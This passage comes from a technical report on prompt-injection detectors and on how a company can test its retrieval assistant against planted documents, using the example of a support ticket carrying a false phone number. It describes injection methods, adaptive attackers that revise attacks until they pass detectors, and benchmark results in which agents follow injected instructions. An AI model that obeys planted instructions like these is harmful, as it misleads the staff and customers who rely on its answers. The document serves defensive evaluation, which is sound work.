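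Liu's test is closer to retrieval. It includes 7,504 harmless chunks of 80 to 220 words from business emails, educational web pages and README files with instructions for installing and using software. The 15 detectors flagged between 0.1% of these chunks (one version of Prompt Guard 2) and 99.9% (JasperLS, an older detector). PIGuard, which the developers of NotInject designed to avoid this kind of false alarm, flagged 9.4%.

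Markup can also cause false positives. The README chunks that PIGuard flagged were full of tables, badges and links rather than instructions. When Liu stripped out the markup, PIGuard's false positive rate on README files fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Converting pages to plain text may therefore reduce false alarms, but it also removes evidence that a sentence was hidden.

Detectors also flagged harmless output from software tools. Liu collected such outputs by replaying the correct tool calls from AgentDojo without any attack. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a short message confirming that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of the outputs, and since a task usually needs several tool calls, it would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of the tool outputs. Because a detector can have a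 low false positive rate on one kind of text and a high rate on another, the company would have to measure the rate on its own tickets, manuals and emails.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Developers often train and test a detector on separate parts of one collection of examples. Both parts share the same sources and formatting, so the detector can do well by recognising where a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters by training a classifier on all but one of 18 public data sets, which held about 105,000 texts in total, and testing it on the one left out. The classifier used a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

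The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary splits but fell to 0.912 when whole data sets were held out. Fomin repeated the test with three other language models and found drops of 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

A separate classifier could identify which data set a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these sets was enough to classify its texts correctly. However, disabling the features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, so those shortcuts may not be the whole explanation.

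The result on the Enron messages is the most worrying for a company that searches its email. All the messages were harmless, and the classifier labeled 99.2% of them correctly when it had trained on other Enron messages. When it had trained on none, its accuracy fell to 82.6%, so it flagged about one harmless email in six.

Fomin also tested off-the-shelf detectors on indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them, and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. ProtectAI v2 caught 8%, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. Deepset's detector caught nearly every attack of every kind, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

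An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to choose one. The Gate AI evaluation, described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), therefore uses the same threshold for every data set, set at a low false positive rate. Liu instead set the threshold separately for each benchmark, so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in it. Liu's method favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose its threshold in advance. The table shows the percentage of injections that six detectors caught. The injections in the τ-bench column are InjecAgent's attacks, which Liu placed in product names in a simulated shop.

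| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard had the highest BIPIA score but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which probably explains the difference. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were in that training data, but they came from the same source as the training inputs and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

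Training a detector on the attack text seems to matter less than training it on the format. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not. Horizon-Labs did best on both simulated agents. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, but Liu found none of the attacks used on the agents in the training data that could be checked.

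BIPIA's emails and tables may be a closer match than the other two benchmarks' records for an assistant that retrieves emails and web pages. Apart from PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA was Sheltron, which caught 57.2% of the injections. Instructions to do a harmless but unrelated task were especially hard to catch. A false positive rate of 1% is still high for a mostly clean corpus. If one in 10,000 texts contains an injection, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every injection.

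### Real web pages

*BrowseSafe++* has the best public evidence on detectors in daily use. Its developers started with pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged some of these, and others matched a list of suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left 1.09 million pages. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the developers kept the 5.3% of pages that received at least four of six votes for an injection.

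That figure covers both the classifier and the phrase list, but it also puts an upper limit on the classifier's precision. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages before duplicates were removed. Even if all 58,036 confirmed pages had been among them, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have been false by the judges' standard. The classifier may have been set to flag pages generously, and the judges can be wrong too, but the base-rate formula would predict this result.

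The benchmark pairs each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy that lacks the injection. Both contain the same button labels, menus and help text, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout. The developers prompted 16 models to act as detectors and tested them alongside BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on other pairs from the collection. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

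| Detector | F1, HTML | False positives, HTML | F1, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4 | 93.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3 | 91.3 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0 | 89.0 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3 | 89.5 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 | 84.9 | 3.8 |

Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models but flagged about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages, so a company using it would have to decide whether a refusal counts as an alarm. On Markdown, counting refusals as alarms increased the model's false positive rate from 8.5% to 20.4%.

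BrowseSafe-Guard had a higher F1 score than all the prompted models and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against $19 or more for the frontier models. But it had trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, an advantage that Fomin's method is designed to remove. For retrieval, its result on Markdown matters more than its result on HTML, because Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text, is closer to what most systems index. If one page in 10,000 contained an injection, its error rates imply that about one in 140 alarms would be correct on HTML and one in 800 on Markdown.

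These tests probably overstate every detector's sensitivity. The collection includes only pages that the classifier or a phrase search flagged and the judging models then identified as containing an attack, so it lacks the least conspicuous injections. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection is in a different language from the page, and The Decoder reports that detection fell to 76% on multilingual attacks in an earlier version of the benchmark. In the same tests, three harmless passages that resembled prompts were enough to lower accuracy.

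One result supports running a separate check before generation. The developers also gave 15 of the models an ordinary task on each attacked page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injected instruction, it had flagged the same page when asked only to look for attacks. A model may therefore detect an injection when checking for one but still follow it while doing another task.

### When the attacker can adapt

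All these detection rates were measured on fixed attacks. An attacker who can see whether a text is flagged can keep changing it until it passes, and anyone can download many of the detectors in Liu's study and practise on them in private. According to Fomin, the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the table above as upper bounds.

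*BrowseSafe++* measured how well adaptive attacks work against agents rather than detectors. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five agents. Attacks that only changed the answer worked more often than those that had to change something in the application.

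Adaptation lowers a detector's sensitivity but doesn't change its false positive rate, because the harmless documents stay the same. If the sensitivity in the worked example fell from 99% to 30%, to use invented numbers, precision at a base rate of one in 10,000 would drop from 0.35% to 0.11%. The company would still get about 280 false alarms for every 10,000 passages, and most of the planted tickets would get through.

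## Designing an evaluation on real retrieval contexts

A company can measure its own risk by adding planted documents to a copy of its real corpus, running the whole system on questions staff have asked, and counting how often the attack succeeds. The coffee-machine company, for example, could find out how often a customer's ticket would make the help assistant give staff a false support number. Every choice in the test can change the result, so the success rate means little unless the company also reports those choices.

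### The corpus

The test should use a snapshot, a copy of every file the system indexes on a given day. That includes duplicate tickets, outdated versions of the returns policy, forwarded email threads and signature blocks.

Tidying the snapshot would change the result, because relevant clean passages compete with the planted one. Adding correct passages made attacks much less effective in the 2025 poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. If the coffee-machine company deleted nine near-identical copies of its returns policy, the planted ticket would face less competition in the test than in the live system.

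Clutter also affects the defences. *LLMail-Inject* set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts, using fairly short examples. It later tested the same settings on 1,000 Enron emails, which are longer and full of ordinary requests. Individual detectors flagged between 0% and 5.7% of these emails, but 10% of the emails triggered at least one detector.

The company should copy the original files, because already extracted text would bypass the parser. It should also copy the access permissions, since a ticket that only the repairs team can open can't affect an answer to someone in sales.

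### The questions

The best source of questions is the system's own log, including typing errors, fragments and follow-ups such as "what if it's already open?" A random sample gives the rate over all questions. To get enough relevant cases, the company can add a second sample of questions on the planted ticket's subject and report those results separately.

Many assistants rewrite a question before searching, so the log should contain both versions. When Zhang and colleagues tested a system that rewrote each question using the earlier conversation, attacks became less effective. They think this was because the attackers had designed the planted texts for the original questions.

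The person playing the attacker shouldn't see the test questions. The company could split the log by date, let the attacker read the earlier questions and test on the later ones. The attacker would then know what staff tend to ask about, but not their exact words. An outsider might know even less, with only the public help pages to go on.

A new system has no log of user questions. Public question sets are a poor substitute, because a model may have learned the answers in training. De Stefano and colleagues found that all but one of the models they tested did better on the original wording of public questions than on reworded versions, so they used the reworded ones. The coffee-machine company could instead ask support staff to write questions without looking at the documents, because people who have just read a passage tend to reuse its words, which makes retrieval unrealistically easy.

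### The attacker's access and knowledge

Xu and colleagues propose a minimum set of facts that every security test of a retrieval system should report. It includes the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the configuration of the system, and the uncertainty of the results. For the planted ticket, the attacker's part could look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The public ticket form |
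| Amount of planted text | One ticket of up to 400 words |
| Knowledge of the questions | Likely subjects, but no exact wording |
| Knowledge of the system | The type of embedding model, but not the prompt or the other documents |
| Feedback | None |
| Budget | 100 drafts, tried on a copy that the attacker has built |

Chang and colleagues state their attacker's abilities in this way, including a limit on the number of requests to the embedding model.

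The tester should submit the ticket through a test copy of the real form. The form may remove formatting, cut long messages or add a header, and any of these could change whether the system retrieves the ticket.

### Host text and control documents

The text around a planted instruction can determine whether the system retrieves it, so the company should test several versions. One could contain only the instruction, another could add it to a genuine ticket about returns, and a third could be a ticket written to rank well. If the company tested only the first, it might wrongly conclude that the retriever keeps planted instructions from reaching the model.

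Each planted ticket also needs a control, which is the same ticket with a harmless sentence of similar length in place of the instruction. Without one, the company couldn't tell whether an answer changed because of the instruction or because the extra ticket pushed the returns policy out of the top-k.

The attacker's goal should be harmless and easy to recognise. The "false" support number could be a spare one that the company owns and that appears nowhere else in the corpus. If the assistant gives that number to a member of staff, it must have come from the planted ticket.

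### Re-indexing and the clean run

Yin and colleagues ran their shopping assistant on a clean corpus first, then replaced a listing with its altered version, rebuilt the index and ran everything again. With a control ticket, the sequence is:

1. Index the clean snapshot and run every question.
2. Add the control ticket, re-index and run the same questions.
3. Replace the control with the planted ticket, re-index and run them again.
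4. Remove the planted ticket and check that the original search results return.

The clean run shows what the system gets wrong without an attacker. In the study by De Stefano and colleagues, for example, the clean system failed to answer about a quarter of the questions correctly, so the attack did not cause every failure in the later runs.

Some differences between runs are random. A model can answer the same question in different ways, and many vector databases search only approximately, so rebuilding an index may slightly change the results. Running the clean system twice shows how much variation to expect.

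Planting several tickets at once saves time, but tickets on the same subject compete for retrieval. De Stefano and colleagues avoided this by building a separate corpus for each optimised document. Planting ten tickets on ten unrelated subjects also solves the problem and takes less work.

### What to log

The log should allow the company to calculate the three stage measures that Yin and colleagues used, and to investigate any surprising result.

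| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Parsing and chunking | Whether the whole instruction is in the index, and in which chunk |
| Retrieval | The query after rewriting, the planted chunk's rank and score, and the score of the k-th clean chunk |
| Reranking | The chunk's new rank and whether it goes to the generator |
| Detection | The score and whether the detector blocked the chunk |
| Generation | The full input, the answer and the model version |
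| Tools | Every call and its contents |

*LLMail-Inject* shows the value of such a log. Participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a particular message to a particular address. For each submission, the organisers recorded whether the system retrieved the email, whether it escaped detection, whether the assistant called the email tool, and whether the recipient and the message were correct.

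The first phase had about 371,000 submissions, and the system retrieved about 362,000 of them. The table shows what happened to those emails next, in rounded counts.

| Outcome | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The model carried out the full instruction about 24,400 times, but the detectors had flagged 88% of those emails. Only the remaining 3,000, shown in the bottom left cell, counted as successes. They made up less than 1% of submissions, so the success rate alone would have hidden how often the model followed the instruction.

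The assistant called the tool for 19% of flagged emails but 4% of the others. The organisers see a trade-off, because wording that escapes detection may also be less effective on the model. Part of the gap may instead come from contest levels that had no detector and relied on spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can recognise it as data. Every email on those levels counted as not flagged, even though spotlighting itself was meant to stop the model from calling the tool.

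### An attacker who adapts

A customer who files one ticket and never sees the answer can't adapt to the assistant, but other attackers can, so the company should also test the assistant against an attacker who revises the ticket after each failure. It should state how many attempts this attacker gets and what they see after each one, and report the success rate after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

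Xu and colleagues recommend giving the attacker every non-secret detail of a defence. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers came close to this by telling participants how the defences worked and which stages each email had passed, but they withheld the assistant's replies, its system prompt and the exact names of its tools.

Teams that beat a level of the contest first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier and 506 times against a language model acting as a detector. These averages leave out teams that gave up. The counts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 426 for the classifier, so a median would be more informative.

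The organisers also reported the share of teams that succeeded, because the plain success rate depends on which levels people spent their time on. With GPT-4o-mini, on the level where the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 32% beat the language-model detector and 17% beat all the defences combined.

The attacker should refine the ticket on one set of questions and test the final version on another. If someone tries 100 versions on the same 50 questions and reports only the best, part of that version's success will be luck.

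### Usefulness and delay

An assistant that refuses every question would have an attack success rate of zero. The company therefore needs to measure, with and without each defence, how many ordinary questions the system answers correctly and how many it refuses. It should repeat these measurements with the planted ticket in the corpus, since an attack that fails to achieve its goal can still ruin the answer.

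Average delay can hide slow cases. In Guo and Wei's tests, sanitising pages added 31 milliseconds to the median response time but 154 milliseconds to the 95th percentile, the time that only one response in 20 exceeds. If people have to review a detector's alarms, the company should count those hours too.

### Judging success

A text search can find the planted phone number, but someone still has to decide whether the assistant recommended it or warned against it. The company should count mixed answers separately, as De Stefano and colleagues do, because some staff will call the wrong number if the assistant gives both the real and the false support numbers.

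Tool actions are easier to check, as long as the company compares them with the clean run. If the assistant sends the same email in the clean run, the attack didn't cause it.

Large tests usually need an automatic judge. Guo and Wei combined pattern checks with a small classifier and compared its decisions with those of human raters. Of the answers it counted as successes, 92% were real successes (precision), and it found 89% of all real successes (recall). Among the errors they examined, most missed successes followed the planted instruction in different words over several sentences. Most false alarms were cautious comments about the instruction.

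### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the precision and recall apply to the test in question, the correction is

true rate = observed rate × precision / recall.

Suppose the judge counts 227 successes in 1,000 answers, matching the 22.7% rate that Guo and Wei observed on real web pages without a defence. With a precision of 0.92, about 209 of those are real successes. The judge detects only 89% of real successes, so the total is 209 / 0.89, or about 235, which gives a corrected rate of 23.5%.

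The formula printed in Guo and Wei's paper divides by the precision, which would give 27.7%. It should multiply by the precision, because correcting for false alarms should lower the number of successes. The error is probably a misprint, since they report that the correction changed their main results by at most 0.6 percentage points. For the drop from 24.9% with no defence to 4.7% with all defences, the printed formula would change the result by about 4.5 points and the correct one by about 0.7.

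The audit also has a problem with its counts. Guo and Wei say that it covered 1,200 answers, but the four groups add up to 1,400:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 498 | 62 |
| People: failure | 43 | 797 |

These counts reproduce the published precision, recall and agreement score, and they match the statement that about 40% of the answers were real successes. The total of 1,200 is therefore more likely to be the mistake.

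A larger difficulty is that precision depends on how common real successes are, as it does for detectors. The precision of 0.92 applies when 40% of attacks succeed, and it would be lower in a test where few do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore bases its correction on the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of failures that it labels correctly. Neither depends directly on how common successes are. If f is the judge's false alarm rate, or 1 minus its specificity, then

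true rate = (observed rate − f) / (recall − f).

In the audit, f is 43 / 840, or 5.1%. The table applies both corrections to the results on real web pages.

| Test | Observed | Using precision and recall | Using recall and false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attacks | 22.7% | 23.5% | 21.0% |
| No defence, adaptive attacks | 28.9% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| All defences, fixed attacks | 4.3% | 4.4% | Below zero |
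| All defences, adaptive attacks | 5.4% | 5.6% | 0.3% |

The corrections give similar results without a defence, but the second one fails when the defences are on. A judge with a false alarm rate of 5.1% should flag about 5.1% of answers even if no attack succeeds, yet this one flagged only 4.3%. Its false alarm rate on those answers must have been lower than in the audit, which may have contained harder cases. When Guo and Wei had people score part of the results, the average success rates changed by no more than 0.8 points, so the defences probably worked about as well as reported.

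The audit still can't show whether the defended rate is 1% or 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one audit for several models without justification, and the same caution makes sense for defences. The paper also warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

When successful injections are rare, the simplest solution is for a person to read every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags 4.3% of 1,000 answers, that means reading 43 flagged answers and perhaps 300 others.

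### How many questions to ask

If an attack fails on all n questions in a test, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 200 questions, this is about 1.5%. A much lower rate can still do damage in a busy system. If 50,000 questions bring the planted text into the model's input, and the model follows it in 0.1% of cases, the attacker succeeds 50 times. A test with 200 such questions would have an 82% chance of finding no successes. The company would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

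The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 200 questions are ten wordings each of 20 underlying questions, and the ten wordings always give the same result, the test has only 20 independent cases and the upper limit is 14%.

Comparing defences takes more data than finding a serious weakness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 1,140 questions for each defence. Testing both defences on the same questions usually reduces that number, because it removes some of the variation between questions.

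A test can also fail because the attacks are too weak. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested a filter meant to keep pages with injected instructions out of a model's input. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter removed such pages, but the researchers could not confirm a single successful attack without it, so they concluded that the follow-up couldn't show whether the filter reduced the attack success rate. A short trial of the attacks on the undefended system would reveal this problem before the main test.

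The stage log can reduce the compute needed to study rare successes. Searching usually takes far less compute than generating an answer, so the company could run retrieval on all 50,000 questions in its log and run the generator only when the planted ticket reaches its input. If that happens for 500 questions, and the model follows the instruction in 40% of those cases, the rate over all questions is 0.4%. The saving is smaller if the reranker is also a large language model.

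### Existing attempts

Several published evaluations include important parts of this design, but none combines a company's real corpus, logged questions, and an adaptive attacker with a stated budget.

Guo and Wei came closest on the corpus. In addition to their artificial pages, they tested 2,350 crawled pages from blogs, product documentation and technical forums, with at most 105 from any one domain. The attack success rates were:

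| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitising | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The increase under adaptive attack was 1.1 points with all the defences on, compared with 6.2, but both rates rose by about a quarter in relative terms. Guo and Wei don't state how many attempts the adaptive attacker had or where the questions came from, and their collection of 2,350 pages is small. They also leave out pages that scripts assemble in the browser, which a parser may handle differently.

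*LLMail-Inject* represents the attacker much better. It collected 461,640 submissions over two phases, and the organisers strengthened the defences between phases. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defences combined. The organisers had changed the detectors, the prompts and the text cleaning at the same time, so they can't tell which change helped most.

Retrieval was hardly an obstacle in this contest, since the system retrieved about 98% of the emails in the first phase. On two of the four levels, the assistant read the most recent emails, and the attacker's was always among them. On the other two, the simulated user always asked the same question and participants knew its topic. The mailbox was also synthetic, so the contest gives little evidence of how often an attacker's email would outrank real ones.

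The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has the widest range, with 13 attacks and 7 defences. It tests each type of attack on 100 target questions that the clean system doesn't already answer the way the attacker wants. When the group added correct passages, the success rate of the attack that held up best still fell from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions, and then to 20% on the largest version. However, the questions are public, most of the attackers know them in advance, and the attackers aim for false answers or refusals.

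The group ran each test five times and reported the average. This reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. With 100 questions, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

### Privacy and possible harm

Support tickets and staff questions contain names, addresses and complaints, so the company should run the test inside its own systems, with the same access rules as the live assistant, and delete the snapshot afterwards. Replacing names with invented ones gives more protection but may change what the retriever returns. The company can check this by comparing the top-k results for a sample of questions before and after the replacement.

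These precautions make the test hard for outsiders to repeat, since the company can publish its method and results but not its data. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers could release everything except one commercial detector, because they had written synthetic emails instead of using a real mailbox, and participants had agreed that their submissions would become public.

Researchers shouldn't plant test instructions on the live web or in public forums. Other people's assistants might read and follow them, and archives may keep copies after the researchers delete the page. Adding the instruction to a local copy of a crawled page tests the same parser without these risks. Tools should be dummies that record each request, so an email tool, for example, never sends a real message.

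Publishing successful attacks can help attackers as well as defenders. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers acknowledge this but argue that the contest covered one narrow simulated task and that developers need the examples to improve their defences. A company that finds a working attack on a commercial model has less reason to publish its text and should report it to the developer first.

### Results that age

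A result applies to one combination of model, prompt, retriever and corpus, and any of these may change within months. Zhang and colleagues wanted to check an earlier study that reported higher success rates than theirs, but the model it used, PaLM 2, was no longer available.

Stored attacks also become less useful as tests over time. When the *LLMail-Inject* organisers replayed emails from the contest on newer models, GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting followed 22.8% of them, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 may be more resistant, but its lower rate may also reflect that participants wrote the emails for other models. Because the collection is public, developers can train on it, so a low score in future may show only that a model has learned to resist these particular attacks.

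New attacks provide a partial check. The organisers had GPT-5.4 write 500 emails using techniques from successful submissions. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

A fixed snapshot lets testers compare this month's system with last month's, but it gradually stops resembling the live corpus. The coffee-machine company could keep one snapshot for comparing defences and take a new one every three months to estimate its current risk. Each time, it should run the current system on both snapshots to tell how much of any change in the results comes from the corpus.

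### A small test and a full one

One team could run a useful version in a week or two. The full version would take months and probably need outside attackers.

| | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | One snapshot | Several snapshots, taken over time |
| Questions | 200 random ones from the log, plus 100 on the planted subjects | Several thousand, from after the attacker's cut-off date |
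| Planted documents | Ten tickets on separate subjects, each with a control | Many types of text, through every entry point that outsiders can use |
| Attacker | One employee with no feedback | People and automated tools, with several stated budgets |
| Judge | A person reads every answer that contains the planted number | An automatic judge, with a separate human audit for each model and defence |
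| Usefulness and delay | Correct answers and response times on the 200 random questions | The same for every defence, during and without an attack |

The small version needs 900 answers because the system answers the same 300 questions on each of the clean, control and planted corpora. It can show whether the parser keeps hidden text, whether ordinary questions retrieve the planted tickets, and which stage stops them. If the assistant repeats the false number for a third of the questions about returns, the company will not need advanced statistics to detect it.

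A good result from the small version is much less informative. If no attack succeeds in the 200 random questions, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, and the single employee may have written weak tickets. The test is also too small to show which of two fairly good defences is better.

The full version can estimate a success rate, with a confidence interval, for each entry point and attacker's budget. It can also show how much each defence reduces that rate, how many correct answers it loses, and how much delay it adds. To keep the comparison fair, the testers should hold back some types of attack while they develop the defences. Zhou and colleagues held back some categories of instruction but used all four methods of building attacks during development, so they limit their conclusions to those four methods.

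Even the full version can't show how many customers will try to attack the assistant, so it can't predict the number of incidents in a year. Its rates also apply only to this company's documents and to attacks the testers thought of or their tools found.
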